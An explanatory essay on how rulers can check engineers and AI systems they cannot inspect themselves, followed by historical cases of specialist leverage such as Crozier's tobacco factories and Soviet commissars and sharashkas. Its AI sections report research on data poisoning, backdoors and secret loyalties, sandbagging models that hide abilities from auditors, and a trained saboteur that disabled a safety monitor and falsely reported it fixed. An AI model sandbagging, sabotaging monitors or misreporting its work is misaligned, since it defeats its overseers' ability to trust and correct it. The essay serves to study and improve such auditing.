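Nobody can read all the data used to train a base model. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) cites research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models of very different sizes. The person who plants it needn't work for the vendor. *AI Integrity* reports that in 2025 a security researcher planted a weakness in the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 by leaving text in public collections of code.

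Strict permissions can limit the damage from a model that nobody can check, but not the harm it can do through its ordinary work. For example, a system that decides benefit claims must be allowed to refuse them, so its permissions can't prevent it from refusing valid claims.

### Secret loyalty, open loyalty and error

Suppose the system wrongly refuses hundreds of claims from a town on strike. The ruler may have ordered this, in which case the system is openly loyal to him and the order is probably in its prompt. Or the refusals may be an error, perhaps because nobody added the town's new postcodes to the records. Or someone may have trained the model to find excuses for refusing these claims, to turn the town against the ruler. The system then has a secret loyalty. Forethought compares such a system to a spy who seems to serve one master while working for another.

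An engineer who plans a betrayal will want it to look like an error. To tell the two apart, the ruler can have the apparent cause fixed and see whether the problem continues. Suppose a model refuses people whose postcodes are missing from its configuration. If the refusals stop once someone adds the postcodes, the omission was probably an honest mistake. If the model goes on refusing the same people for new reasons, the ruler has grounds for suspicion.

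Hidden behaviours also differ in how capable the model has to be. Banerjee and Aarne consider a general political bias the least worrying kind, because ordinary tests can detect it fairly easily. A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase or circumstance sets off, and they think attackers can already build one. A sophisticated secret loyalty would need no trigger, because the model would work out how to serve its master in each new situation. They don't think current models are capable enough for this, but they expect this could change soon.

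Forethought thinks the greatest risk of secret loyalties comes from the leaders of AI projects, rather than from government officials or foreign adversaries, so the ruler's own staff may not be the main risk.

### How well auditors find hidden behaviour

Researchers can test auditors by planting a hidden behaviour in a model and asking them to find it without telling them what it is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 2025 exercise by Samuel Marks and colleagues in which three of four teams found the model's hidden aim, which was to exploit flaws in the scoring system used to train it.

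Auditors did much worse in a contest that the UK's AI Security Institute ran with two partners. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two were *sandbagging*, or hiding an ability during tests, and three were honest. A blue team of similar size had to work out which were which. The red team could give any model harmless oddities, such as a habit of switching languages, so that honest models would look suspicious too.

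In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to question the models and examine their internal activity, with a weaker model it knew to be honest for comparison. It classified one of the five models correctly, catching one sandbagger but missing the other and accusing all three honest models. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could train the models further. It found the sandbagger it had missed but still classified only two of the five correctly, slightly fewer than the average of 2.5 it would have got by tossing a coin for each model.

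This test involved only one team and five models, so it doesn't give a reliable detection rate. But a minister who acted on the blue team's advice would have dismissed three innocent engineers.

Removing the hidden behaviour was easier than detecting it. Training on a single correct answer from the relevant test restored the full ability of both sandbaggers. It also improved some of the honest models, so improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. A ruler could retrain every model as a precaution, without accusing anyone. This is more promising for a benefit system, where officials know what a correct decision looks like, than for a model that advises the ruler on which generals to promote.

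Anthropic had more success with models that didn't try to hide. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage the company's own work and mixed them with two models that hadn't been trained to do so. An AI auditor generated about 2,100 test conversations. Bowman, who does a similar job when the company checks its real models, then had two hours to study the results. He classified all five models correctly and was more than 97 percent sure about the saboteurs. In one conversation, a saboteur that had to repair a crashing safety monitor disabled the monitor's detection of misbehaviour and reported that the monitor was fixed.

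The AI auditor's own reports and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had nearly always noticed the sabotage in individual conversations, but it lost this evidence when summarising thousands of them. A minister with time to read only the summary might have approved the other two.

Other work in 2026 has produced better tools. Sheshadri and colleagues built a standard set of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour in 35.5 percent of its attempts, with ten guesses per attempt. The best tool, which uses another AI to write many varied openings for the model to continue, raised this to 58 percent. On the hardest group of models, the average across all the tools was 22 percent. Tools that use a model's internals did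 worse than the best tools that use only its output, so an agency may not lose much if its vendor won't reveal those internals.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an add-on that makes a model describe what it has learned. An investigator with the add-on succeeded 59 percent of the time on the same 56 models. They also tried it on a model with 52 known habits that served a single hidden aim. Its descriptions included 16 of the habits but never the aim. A ruler might similarly learn that his benefit system is biased against three towns without learning who wanted the bias.

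*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) shows that the add-on can also make a model report hidden behaviours it does not have. The paper's own version, which needs the model's training data, detected all seven behaviours tested and produced about half as many false reports. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that works without knowing what triggers the behaviour, but does not yet compare it properly with other methods.

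*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that outside testing mostly failed to detect narrow hidden loyalties in small open models, while checks of the training data worked better. These results suggest that an inspector is worth having but can't certify that a fine-tuned model is safe.

### Who inspects the inspector

A ruler who can't inspect fine-tuning himself has to hire someone who can, and then wonder whether that inspector is loyal. He could hire a second inspector to watch the first, but he would have to wonder about her loyalty too.

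In practice, a leader doesn't need to trust the inspector as much as the engineer, provided the inspector can read the configuration but not change it. A disloyal engineer can do harm alone, whereas a disloyal inspector could conceal harm done by someone else or accuse an innocent engineer.

Suppose 5 percent of engineers and 5 percent of inspectors are disloyal, independently of one another, and that every disloyal engineer makes a hidden change. A loyal inspector finds such a change 60 percent of the time, while a disloyal one never reports it. The chance that a hidden change survives is then:

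5% × (5% + 95% × 40%) = 2.15 percent.

| Who inspects the engineer's work | Chance that a hidden change survives |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 5% |
| One ordinary inspector | 2.15% |
| One inspector who is certain to be loyal | 2% |
| One ordinary inspector who finds 90% of changes | 0.7% |
| Two ordinary inspectors, working independently | 0.9% |

Ensuring that the inspector is loyal hardly helps, because he mostly fails through lack of skill. A ruler choosing between a loyal inspector and an able one should therefore usually choose the able one, at least while the tools are this poor.

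This advice fails if the inspector and the engineer are old friends who would turn disloyal together. Two inspectors may also be less useful than the table suggests if they rely on the same tool and miss the same things.

The ruler can protect engineers from false accusations by requiring an inspector to demonstrate any fault he reports. For example, the inspector could submit two applications that differ only in the applicant's town and show that the system approves one and refuses the other. The minister can follow this demonstration even if she could never have thought of it herself. Sheshadri and colleagues found a similar gap in their AI investigators, which often had good evidence but failed to come up with the right hypothesis.

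An inspector can't prove that a system has no hidden faults. If he reports no faults, the system may have none, or he may have been careless or bribed, and the ruler can't tell which.

### Rival teams, outside auditors and the public

The ruler could have two teams of engineers check each other's work and pay them for every fault they demonstrate, which would give them a reason to look harder. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* that auditors with the full record of an expert's work mostly missed deliberate sabotage, but that several auditors between them caught more than one alone.

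The teams might not stay rivals, however. They may tacitly agree to overlook each other's faults, or an engineer may plant a fault for a friend on the other team to find, so that the two can share the reward. The teams will also disagree about what counts as a fault. Whoever settles these disagreements gains power over both teams, and if the ruler has no technical training, that person will probably be an adviser.

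An outside auditor is less likely to share the engineers' friendships and grievances. Forethought recommends that auditors examine the model, its training data and the code that trained it. An auditor with this much access learns where the system is weak. Banerjee and Aarne propose that teams from US intelligence agencies test the security of AI infrastructure, but a ruler who fears a coup may not want his spies to know his systems' weaknesses. If the law forbids an agency to use a system that the auditor hasn't approved, the auditor can also block changes the ruler wants.

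A ruler with something to hide can't show an auditor the AI's whole configuration. An auditor checking whether the AI is secretly loyal to an engineer may instead find instructions that make it loyal to the ruler, such as one to delay payments in towns that voted against him. He therefore has to rely more on the engineers' loyalty than a law-abiding ruler would.

Publishing the prompts is cheaper than an audit and lets people who know things the minister doesn't check them. Once Lavingia had published his prompts for the Veterans Affairs contract tool, a procurement expert could point out that the model had no way to tell whether a price was fair. In the housing example, a tenants' charity would probably notice how the 14-day rule affects people whose landlords are slow. But publishing the prompts wouldn't reveal anything an engineer had hidden in the fine-tuning.

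Publishing the prompt gives journalists, opposition parties and claimants more power over the ruler, since they can object to instructions they would otherwise never have seen. It also helps fraudsters. If the prompt requires a bank statement only from applicants who declare savings above £6,000, some people with more than that will declare £5,900.

### AI inspectors from another supplier

An AI inspector can check every change at any hour, and if it comes from a different company, the people who built the original model don't control it. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, one auditing agent found 7 of 10 behaviours that researchers had planted in test models. Anthropic also used automated auditors in a collaboration with OpenAI that tested what harmful actions models might attempt in simulated, high-stakes situations. Anthropic wasn't trying to measure how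 the models behave in ordinary use, which is what a benefit office would most need to know.

The second supplier gains some of the power the first loses. It could overlook a fault, or exaggerate one to win the contract. Forethought recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, which would make it harder for any one provider to do this unnoticed.

What an AI inspector finds can also depend on how it is configured. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) gave AI auditors different background material and measured how much cheating they drew out of models on coding tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, one model's average score rose from 1.7 to 6.1 when the auditor received a description of a related test and records of the model's past attempts at it. In another case, giving the auditor real software as inspiration lowered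 the score from 4.8 to 1.3. The three AI judges that scored the results, each from a different developer, agreed only moderately.

Whoever sets up the inspector can affect what it finds, perhaps without meaning to. A small agency might well have the administrator who already looks after its benefit system set up the inspector too. He could instruct it to skip any file he had changed himself, and the minister would receive a report showing no problems.

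## Whether scarcity gives the engineers bargaining power

A minister who discovers that an engineer has been exempting his friends from a housing rule can dismiss him only if she can manage without him. If nobody else knows how to keep the benefit system running, she may have to overlook what he did, and perhaps raise his pay to keep him.

An engineer's *leverage* is the most a ruler would concede to keep him. The concession might be a bonus, a promotion or the withdrawal of an order the engineer dislikes. An engineer can have leverage without the power to do harm in secret, and vice versa. If he has hidden a bias in the model's fine-tuning, he can't bargain with it without revealing it. An honest engineer whose work passes every inspection may still have a lot of leverage, because the ruler would lose so much if the engineer left.

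### The most an engineer could demand

The most a ruler should concede to keep an engineer is roughly the loss from each day of interruption multiplied by the number of days it takes to replace him. Suppose benefit payments stop when the engineer leaves, which costs the ruler 1 million a day. The limit is 60 million if finding and training a successor takes 60 days, but only 5 million if a successor can take over in five.

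The engineer will usually get much less. He would lose his salary by leaving, so the ruler may not believe his threat to leave. The ruler may also prefer to lose him, because giving in would encourage the next engineer to try the same thing.

An AI system doesn't normally stop on the day an engineer resigns. Suppose it runs for 40 days before something breaks. If a successor is ready after 60 days, the system is down for 20 days and the ruler loses 20 million. The ruler loses nothing if the successor is ready after 30.

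The engineers' leverage also depends on how many of them threaten to leave at once. Suppose any one of five engineers could run the system alone. If only one resigns, it costs the ruler nothing, so he has no leverage. If all five leave together and a new team needs 60 days, the most they can demand is again 60 million, or 12 million each. But once four have gone, the fifth could ask for the whole 60 million to stay. Each engineer therefore has a reason to let the others resign first, and the ruler has to win over only one of them.

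### Power over breakdowns

One of the best-known studies of this kind of power concerns factory machines. The sociologist Michel Crozier began surveying France's state tobacco factories in 1956 (Musselin, *Michel Crozier*, 2024) and published his findings in 1964.

*Les ateliers du Monopole Industriel*, a French teaching case based on the survey, describes workshops that each had 60 to 120 production workers, most of them women, and about a dozen maintenance workers. Rules set how much everyone had to produce and assigned jobs by seniority. But no rule could determine when a machine would break down, and each maintenance worker had sole charge of three machines. If a repair took less than an hour and a half, the production workers had to make up the lost output. If it took longer, they had to move to other machines or to dull, worse-paid work elsewhere.

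Only 33 percent of the production workers said that the maintenance workers did what they could to repair machines quickly. Yet 84 percent said they got on well with their own maintenance worker, while 52 percent said their colleagues got on well with the maintenance workers. Perhaps the production workers were reluctant to criticise someone whose help they would need the next time a machine stopped.

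The maintenance workers gained authority that their jobs didn't formally give them. They regarded the production workers as their subordinates and often interfered in their work, although the workshop had supervisors to oversee it. They also led the two unions, to which three-quarters of the production workers belonged.

Crozier argues in *The Bureaucratic System of Organization* that when rules make nearly everything in an organisation predictable, anyone who controls one of the few remaining uncertainties has power over the people it affects. The fewer uncertainties remain, the more power each one gives. Experts benefit most, as long as their work cannot be reduced to rules.

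An automated benefit office resembles the tobacco factory. Software assesses the forms and sends the payments, and the remaining staff know what they will do each day. But if the model starts refusing valid claims, they have to wait for the engineer who can find out why.

The engineers could use this dependence without resigning. Crozier describes how French public employees sometimes went on strike by obeying every rule to the letter, which nearly stopped work. Suppose a ministry requires a week of tests before any change to a prompt, and its engineers normally skip some tests when a repair is urgent. If they start running every test, each repair takes a week, and the minister can hardly punish them for following her own rules.

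Power like this may be safest when nobody discusses it. In the research methods appendix to *Actors and Systems*, Crozier and Friedberg (1980) recall presenting the survey's results to the factory workers. The maintenance workers disputed many of the findings, and the union officials among them played down the conflict with other groups. Crozier and Friedberg think too much publicity would have threatened an arrangement that suited the maintenance workers.

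Engineers face a similar difficulty. A ruler who doesn't know that only one person can repair his benefit system has no reason to offer that person anything. But if he finds out early enough, he can train somebody else.

Crozier expected resentment of such privileges to produce more rules and more centralisation. A ruler who automates an office to escape his officials' discretion may be doing the same thing. Making the rest of the work predictable increases the power of whoever handles the failures.

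### Which staff would be hardest to lose

*A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power* (Hickson, Hinings and colleagues, 1971) develops Crozier's idea into a general theory of power among an organisation's departments. A department gains power by coping with uncertainty that would otherwise disrupt the others. It must also be central, meaning that the others depend on its work, and hard to replace. The maintenance workers in the tobacco factories met all three conditions.

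The five tested the theory on small breweries and then on packaging factories. In a 1989 account, Hickson, in *Power and Uncertainty in Organizations*, remembers clear results that were easy to explain. A later test was less decisive: Saunders (1990), in *The Strategic Contingencies Theory Of Power*, found partial support for a modified version among 54 administrators at five universities. Breweries and universities are a long way from a ruler and his engineers, but the three conditions help to identify which engineers he should worry about losing:

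| Member of the configuration staff | Problem that person can deal with | What stops if that person leaves | How hard a replacement is to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author of the system prompt | Strange answers after a change of wording | New policies, while the old prompt keeps working | Easy for simple prompts |
| Fine-tuning specialist | Bad decisions with no visible cause | Further training, while the current model keeps working | Hard, unless the vendor or a contractor can do the work |
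| Only holder of a credential | Lockouts and expiring keys | Everything, once a key expires | Easy if the credential can be reset |
| Veteran who knows the old records software | Failures that nobody has written down | Possibly every payment | Very hard, because nobody else knows the software |

The fine-tuning specialist has the rarest skill, but she may have little leverage if the current model is good enough, because the ruler can go months without further training. The model also needs the old software that records who has already received a payment, and the ruler can't run the system without it. The person who maintains that software could therefore be much harder to lose than the specialist, even without knowing anything about AI. Whoever maintained the Dutch child-benefit office's heavily patched software may have been in this position.

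Overlooking one person's knowledge of a single machine can be expensive. Colmellere (2015), in *Repair in Socio-technical Systems*, describes a French drug factory where an unreliable device failed in April 2004 and stopped all production in the plant's biggest workshop. A task force including the head of maintenance and the plant's process expert spent three weeks on wrong diagnoses before asking the maintenance technician who specialised in the device. He traced the fault to a small modification that his only colleague in the workshop had made to try to improve the machine, and the repair took a few hours.

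The technician's knowledge could have saved the factory nearly three weeks of production, but he doesn't seem to have gained much from it. The managers responded by strengthening their own control of the workshop. They added a maintenance engineer to its management, and the maintenance manager got some extra resources, but the workshop still had only two maintenance technicians. The managers had taken three weeks to ask the technician for help, and Colmellere doesn't suggest that he withheld it or demanded anything for it.

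### Federal engineers are scarce, but applicants are not

Federal News Network's *Trump administration builds on Tech Force model to recruit IT workers* reported in June 2026 that nearly 20,000 federal IT workers had left since Trump returned to office. After new hires, the net loss was about 16,700, so agencies had hired roughly one person for every six who left.

The departures should make the remaining engineers harder to replace, especially those who know systems their former colleagues built. But the administration probably didn't think it needed most of the people who left, since layoffs, the firing of recent hires and payments for leaving voluntarily caused much of the wider reduction in federal staff. It therefore isn't likely to offer the remaining engineers much to stay.

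Higher pay gives some engineers a good reason to leave government. The ordinary US federal pay scale tops out at $197,200 in 2026. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, about 500 times the top federal salary. Such offers go to a few researchers who can build the most advanced models. An engineer who maintains a ministry's prompts can't expect one, but may still earn more at a private company.

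A better offer elsewhere makes an engineer's threat to resign believable. Crozier and Friedberg give the example of the parish priest, who became harder for his bishop to command once he could leave the Church without sanctions. But a better offer doesn't increase the ruler's loss when the engineer leaves, and that loss is small if another engineer can take over the next morning.

There may be plenty of candidates. FedScoop reported that the Energy Department had more than 100 applicants for one software engineering post and about 175 for a data scientist post. Many of the skills transfer easily, since agencies use the same few commercial models and an engineer who has written prompts for one can write them for another. It is less clear how many of the applicants could fine-tune a model reliably, and none of them would have known the department's own systems.

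Hiring is slow even when there are many applicants. Bridget Carper Arnone, the department official responsible for the two posts, had wanted ten developers, but her budget was too small. She used the department's AI tools to write a job description faster, then had to wait for a certified specialist to classify the post, because nobody else had the authority to approve it. Crozier saw the same sort of power in low-ranking French officials, who could decide important matters because of their position in the organization.

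The two posts were part of Tech Force, the government's plan to hire about 1,000 technologists for two-year terms. Scott Kupor, the director of OPM, said in an interview soon after the programme began in December 2025 that he expected to start making offers within 30 to 45 days, according to Fox Business' *Inside the Trump administration's AI 'Tech Force' designed to modernize the government*. Federal News Network reported that the first official hire came in May. By mid-June, the government had hired about 250 people, and 100 of them had finished onboarding.

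Delays like this give engineers already in their jobs more leverage. A ruler who loses 1 million a day while waiting for a replacement should concede at most 45 million if the expected wait is 45 days, but might concede about 150 million if it is five months. Careful vetting also lengthens the wait, so if investigators spend three months checking each candidate, an incumbent can demand up to 90 million more, unless the ruler keeps a vetted successor in reserve. An official in the Pentagon's AI office told the same conference that the office had trouble bringing in people with the right security clearances.

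Two-year terms should make individual engineers easier to replace, because an agency that knows when each one will leave can plan the handover. But the terms also give engineers less time to learn a particular system. If it takes six months to understand an old payment system, an engineer spends a quarter of a two-year term learning it. The few people who have worked on the system for ten years may then become even harder to replace.

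Some of those people don't work for the government. Kupor said that agencies relied heavily on contractors and lacked AI specialists of their own. He said the federal government spent about $300 billion a year on full-time employees and about $750 billion on contractors of all kinds. If a contractor's engineer is the only person who understands a benefit system, she can use that to bargain with her employer, and her employer can use it to bargain with the minister. The employer may get more money from the minister without passing any of it on to her.

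Kupor wants to bring some of this work back into government and keep technical talent there for the long term. That goal is in tension with Tech Force, because officials expect many of its members to move to private companies afterwards. The companies that support the programme have also agreed to consider its members for jobs. An engineer who hopes to work for one of these companies may be reluctant to offend it, even when her government job is to check its model.

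### The engineer who kept San Francisco's passwords

Terry Childs managed the computer network that connected many of San Francisco's public offices. In July 2008, he refused to give his superiors the passwords that controlled it. He had set up some of the equipment so that anyone who tried to reset it without the passwords risked erasing its settings. Plenty of other engineers had his general skills, but this setup made his refusal much harder to get around.

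Police arrested Childs, and a judge set bail at $5 million. The city had no administrative control of the network for 12 days, until he gave the passwords to the mayor, Gavin Newsom, who visited him in jail. In 2010, a jury convicted Childs of a felony and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison. A court later ordered him to pay the city about $1.5 million.

Childs obtained only the choice of whom to give the passwords to. The network kept running throughout the dispute, so the city could wait. If the $1.5 million is a fair measure of its loss, the lockout cost about $125,000 a day, a small sum for a city with a budget of several billion dollars. The city could also cancel his leverage by keeping him in jail, which the simple calculation leaves out.

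He was easy to replace once other people had the passwords. A ruler can prevent this kind of leverage with little effort by making sure a second trusted person always has a working credential, although that person could then misuse it.

### The Digital Service resignations

The US Digital Service, which brings technologists into government for short periods, became the US DOGE Service when Trump returned to office in January 2025. On 25 February, 21 of its staff resigned in a joint letter, saying they would not use their skills to damage government systems, endanger Americans' private data or dismantle public services.

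The resignations attracted a lot of publicity, but DOGE carried on with its work. Musk dismissed the staff who resigned as political holdovers who would have lost their jobs anyway. The administration had already laid off about 40 of their colleagues that month, so it was unwilling to make concessions to keep the rest.

No public record appears to show how long it took to fill the 21 posts, or whether all of them were filled. By June 2026, the renamed service was working on projects at a dozen agencies, including many that used AI, according to its acting head, Amy Gleason. She was recruiting technologists for two-year terms, which most could renew once. After four years in government, she said, they no longer bring a private-sector perspective.

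The public may have lost useful work when the 21 staff members resigned. But leverage depends on what the ruler thinks he is losing, and he may not care about losing a project he never wanted. The resignations might have had more effect if the staff had run software that DOGE relied on, or if they had resigned during a failure that only they could repair.

The 21 who left did keep their consciences clear, and DOGE had to find other people to do anything they had refused to do. But their departure may also have been convenient for the ruler, because he no longer had to identify them as opponents.

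### When an AI company's staff object

The employees who build an AI model may have more leverage over their company than over the government. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, in which the company's AI helped the Pentagon analyse drone footage. Google had reason to worry about losing researchers whom its rivals wanted to hire, and it let the contract lapse the following year. But the Pentagon continued the project with other suppliers.

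A similar dispute broke out in February 2026, when the Defense Department pressed Anthropic to drop its limits on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter urging their companies to hold to the same limits. Trump then banned Anthropic's models across the government. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department and said the agreement contained similar protections.

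The signatories may have influenced those terms, but it's hard to know, since OpenAI's leaders had their own reasons to want limits. Signing a letter also puts less pressure on a company than refusing to work, because the companies could disagree with their staff without losing their labor.

An agency that depends on one company's model faces the same problem as a minister who depends on one engineer. The ban on Anthropic gave agencies six months to adapt, but a supplier that withdrew without warning might do serious damage. FedScoop reports that officials at the Secret Service and the State Department are trying to make switching easier by building applications that can connect to several models. If an agency can switch in a week, the supplier and its staff have little bargaining power.

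That protection depends on having another supplier to switch to. The 2026 letter was unusual because employees of competing companies signed it. If the staff of every major supplier refused the same work, being able to connect to five models would not help an agency. But each company would then be tempted, like the last of the five engineers, to accept the work, because a supplier that did so alone could have all the government's business.

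## How authoritarian states have controlled specialists they could not replace

An engineer can use the threat of leaving to bargain only if the ruler will let him go, and authoritarian rulers often won't. The Soviet Union, China and Russia have all depended on specialists whom they distrusted and couldn't quickly replace. These governments kept many of the specialists at work with overseers, threats to their families, prison, privileges and closed borders.

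### Tsarist officers and their commissars

When the Bolsheviks began building the Red Army in 1918, almost everyone in Russia who knew how to run a division had learned to do so in the tsar's army. Leon Trotsky, the commissar for war, recruited tens of thousands of former tsarist officers, by conscription where necessary, and gave them most of the senior commands. Many had friends on the other side of the civil war, and the front line was sometimes only a few miles away.

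Trotsky paired commanders with political commissars, party members who often knew little about war. An order was invalid without the commissar's signature, but under the rules of April 1918, by signing he vouched only that the order had no counter-revolutionary purpose. If he merely thought the plan was foolish, he could complain to his superiors but had to let it go ahead.

Both the officer and the commissar had to sign an order, but the commissar couldn't fully judge what he was signing. Suppose an officer orders a regiment across a river where the enemy is waiting. The commissar should sign if the officer has misjudged the enemy and refuse if the officer is a traitor, but the order looks the same in both cases. Commissars were probably more useful against treason that a layman could recognise, such as a commander preparing to defect.

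To deter desertion, Trotsky ordered a register of officers' families in the autumn of 1918 and warned that traitors would be betraying their own relatives. He later complained that his staff weren't keeping the register properly.

Property ties, like those of the ruler's nephew, mostly deter coups, while hostages mostly deter desertion. An officer whose family is on a register has most to fear if he deserts and the government survives to punish them. If his treason brings the government down quickly, nobody may be left to carry out the threat.

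Some officers changed sides, including Mikhail Muravyov, who commanded the eastern front and rebelled in July 1918. Most did not, and the Red Army won the war. It's hard to know how much of this was due to the commissars and the hostages, because some officers wanted to defend Russia, particularly against Poland in 1920, and others needed the army's rations.

Former tsarist officers were safest while the Red Army had no one to replace them. Two former tsarist colonels served in turn as its commander-in-chief, but neither gained any political power from the post. In the mid-1920s, as Soviet academies produced new commanders, the army began to let trusted commanders issue orders without a commissar's countersignature. In 1930–31 the secret police arrested several thousand former tsarist officers.

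Stalin later alternated between restoring the commissars' power over commanders and removing it, apparently depending on whether he was more worried about disloyalty or about the harm commissars did to military decisions. He restored it in 1937, as he purged the army, and removed it in 1940 after a bad war against Finland. He restored it again in July 1941, just after the German invasion, then abolished it for good in October 1942, during the battle of Stalingrad.

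### The engineers accused of sabotage

Soviet industry also depended on people trained under the tsar. The historian Loren Graham's *The Ghost of the Executed Engineer* (1993) follows one of them, the mining engineer Peter Palchinsky. He had been a deputy minister in the government that the Bolsheviks overthrew, and had helped organise the defence of the Winter Palace against them. The Bolsheviks jailed him, then released him and employed him as a consultant because they needed his knowledge.

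Palchinsky thought engineers should help choose the goals of industrial planning as well as the means. He objected to enormous projects that ignored local geology, transport and the lives of the workers. The secret police arrested him in April 1928 and shot him the following year without a public trial. Graham suspects that he refused to make a false confession, a refusal that would have made him useless as a defendant.

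In 1928 the Soviet state tried 53 engineers and managers from the coal mines around Shakhty, in southern Russia, on charges of flooding mines, wrecking machinery and buying unsuitable equipment on behalf of the former owners. The court sentenced eleven to death, and the authorities shot five. In the Industrial Party trial of 1930, eight technical experts confessed to plotting with France to overthrow the government and take power themselves. The prosecutors named Palchinsky, by then dead, as an earlier leader of the plot. Historians regard the Industrial Party as an invention of the secret police.

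The accusations of sabotage were hard to refute because mines flood and machines break under loyal engineers too, especially when the workers are new and the targets are impossible. An official who couldn't tell a mistake from sabotage could call any accident sabotage, and he had a reason to if he would otherwise be blamed for it.

Punishing people for accidents also gives them less reason to be loyal. Suppose a loyal engineer has a 5 percent chance of going to prison and a saboteur has a 50 percent chance. Loyalty then cuts the risk by 45 percentage points. If the police start arresting engineers whenever a machine breaks, the chances might rise to 40 and 55 percent, and loyalty would cut the risk by only 15 points. An engineer could protect himself better by avoiding decisions, for example by leaving a new machine switched off until he gets a written order to use it.

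Stalin called for better treatment of the old specialists in a speech in June 1931. Since 1928 the party had been sending thousands of its members and other workers to technical colleges to train as the specialists' successors. Many of the new engineers rose quickly because the purges kept creating vacancies. This reduced the state's dependence on people like Palchinsky, but it took years, and novices ran factories in the meantime.

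### Designers in prison

Some engineers continued their work as prisoners. Leonid Ramzin, the main defendant in the Industrial Party trial, developed a new type of boiler in custody, won his release and later received a Stalin Prize. The secret police eventually ran a network of prison design bureaus, known as *sharashkas*. Prisoners lived far better there than in an ordinary labour camp, and the police could send them back to one.

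Lateral Magazine's *Science in the Sharashki* presents the bureaus as a solution to the loyalty problem. The Bolsheviks distrusted the "bourgeois specialists" from before the revolution but needed them because the new "red specialists" had less experience, so they locked up the older specialists and made them work. This explains Ramzin's case but not those of many of the later prisoners. The artillery designer Mikhail Tsirulnikov, for example, was ten at the time of the revolution and graduated from a Soviet military academy in 1931. According to an archive entry from the Iofe Foundation, the secret police sentenced him to eight years in 1939 and put him in a bureau in Leningrad's Kresty prison. During the war the bureau moved to an arms plant in the Urals, where the authorities released him early and made him chief designer.

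Imprisoned specialists could do excellent work. While in custody, Andrei Tupolev's team designed the Tu-2, one of the best Soviet bombers of the Second World War. Shevyrin's *Unknown Pages of Scientists' Courts Special Design Offices* credits prisoners in the Urals with important defence inventions. According to the Saint Petersburg Encyclopaedia, imprisoned architects in Leningrad worked on the secret police headquarters.

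None of this means prison made them more productive. Tupolev had designed successful aircraft as a free man. Sergei Korolev, who later led the Soviet space programme, nearly died in a gold-mining camp before the police moved him to a design bureau. The state shot two leaders of his rocket institute in January 1938, losing any further work from them.

The guards couldn't judge an aircraft design, but a prisoner who wanted to sabotage a bomber had to hide the flaw from the engineers who built the prototype and the crew who flew it in tests. This may be why the secret police could let prisoners with good reason to hate the regime design its weapons.

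### Kapitsa's bargain

The Soviet government barred Pyotr Kapitsa, one of the country's best physicists, from going abroad but did not imprison him. He had worked in Cambridge since 1921 and regularly visited home. In September 1934, as he prepared to return to England, officials told him that he couldn't leave. Kozhevnikov (1991), in *Piotr Kapitza and Stalin's government*, uses Kapitsa's papers and Soviet archives to reconstruct what followed. Nikita Khrushchev claimed in his memoirs that Stalin made the decision himself, but Kozhevnikov found no document to confirm it.

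The government wanted Kapitsa's skill but at first couldn't use it. It promised him an institute and bought copies of his Cambridge equipment, yet he couldn't resume his research until the autumn of 1936. He told one official that the government had stolen a neighbour's violin and was using it to hammer nails.

Once Kapitsa had a laboratory, he quickly made one of his greatest discoveries, that liquid helium can flow without friction. He could hire staff more freely than other directors and order materials from England. He also wrote blunt letters to Soviet leaders, including 45 to Stalin. When police arrested the physicist Lev Landau in 1938, Kapitsa wrote to Stalin that same day, calling Landau one of the country's two leading theoretical physicists, according to an essay in The New York Review of Books. The police released Landau a year later, after Kapitsa had also written to Vyacheslav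 Molotov, the head of the government.

Kozhevnikov notes that Kapitsa never questioned whether the arrests were just. Kapitsa argued that the state needed the people it had arrested, and he chose his cases carefully so that his appeals would remain effective. He helped free two other physicists but failed to free several other scientists.

The physicist George Gamow had failed to return from a conference in 1933, which probably made officials more afraid of losing Kapitsa. Detaining Kapitsa may also have discouraged other scientists abroad from returning. In 1936 the Academy of Sciences invited the chemist Vladimir Ipatiev, who had been abroad for six years, to come home and offered him favourable working conditions. He stayed in the United States. Kozhevnikov doesn't link his decision to Kapitsa's detention, but any scientist abroad could see that they might not be allowed to leave again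 if they visited home.

Kapitsa had invented a machine for making liquid oxygen, which the war effort needed, but factories were slow to produce it. He asked for a government department of his own, and in 1943 he got one. By the end of 1944 its new plant could make about a sixth of the country's liquid oxygen.

In August 1945 the Soviet government set up a committee to build an atomic bomb, under Lavrenty Beria, who had headed the NKVD, the secret police, since 1938. Kapitsa and Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific leader, were the only scientists among its nine members. Kapitsa complained to Stalin that Beria was like a conductor who waved the baton without understanding the score. The Red Army had required experts to get a political overseer's signature. Kapitsa proposed instead that administrators' orders should need a scientist's signature, and he called the scientists who would sign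 them "scientific commissars".

Kapitsa also asked to leave the atomic bomb project. Kozhevnikov suspects that he was trying to gain control of it and didn't really want to leave. If so, he overestimated his leverage. Stalin released him in December 1945, and the project went on under Kurchatov, who had not been considered a top physicist before he took charge.

Within a year Kapitsa had also lost his department and his institute. A commission had reported only slight defects in his newest oxygen machine, but the government ordered a wider review and added three engineers whom he regarded as scientific opponents. The reviewers found German equipment more economical. The Soviet Union and other countries later used Kapitsa's method on a large scale, so the critics were probably wrong, or the government had wanted a pretext. Kozhevnikov thinks Beria was behind the dismissal but admits the evidence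 is circumstantial.

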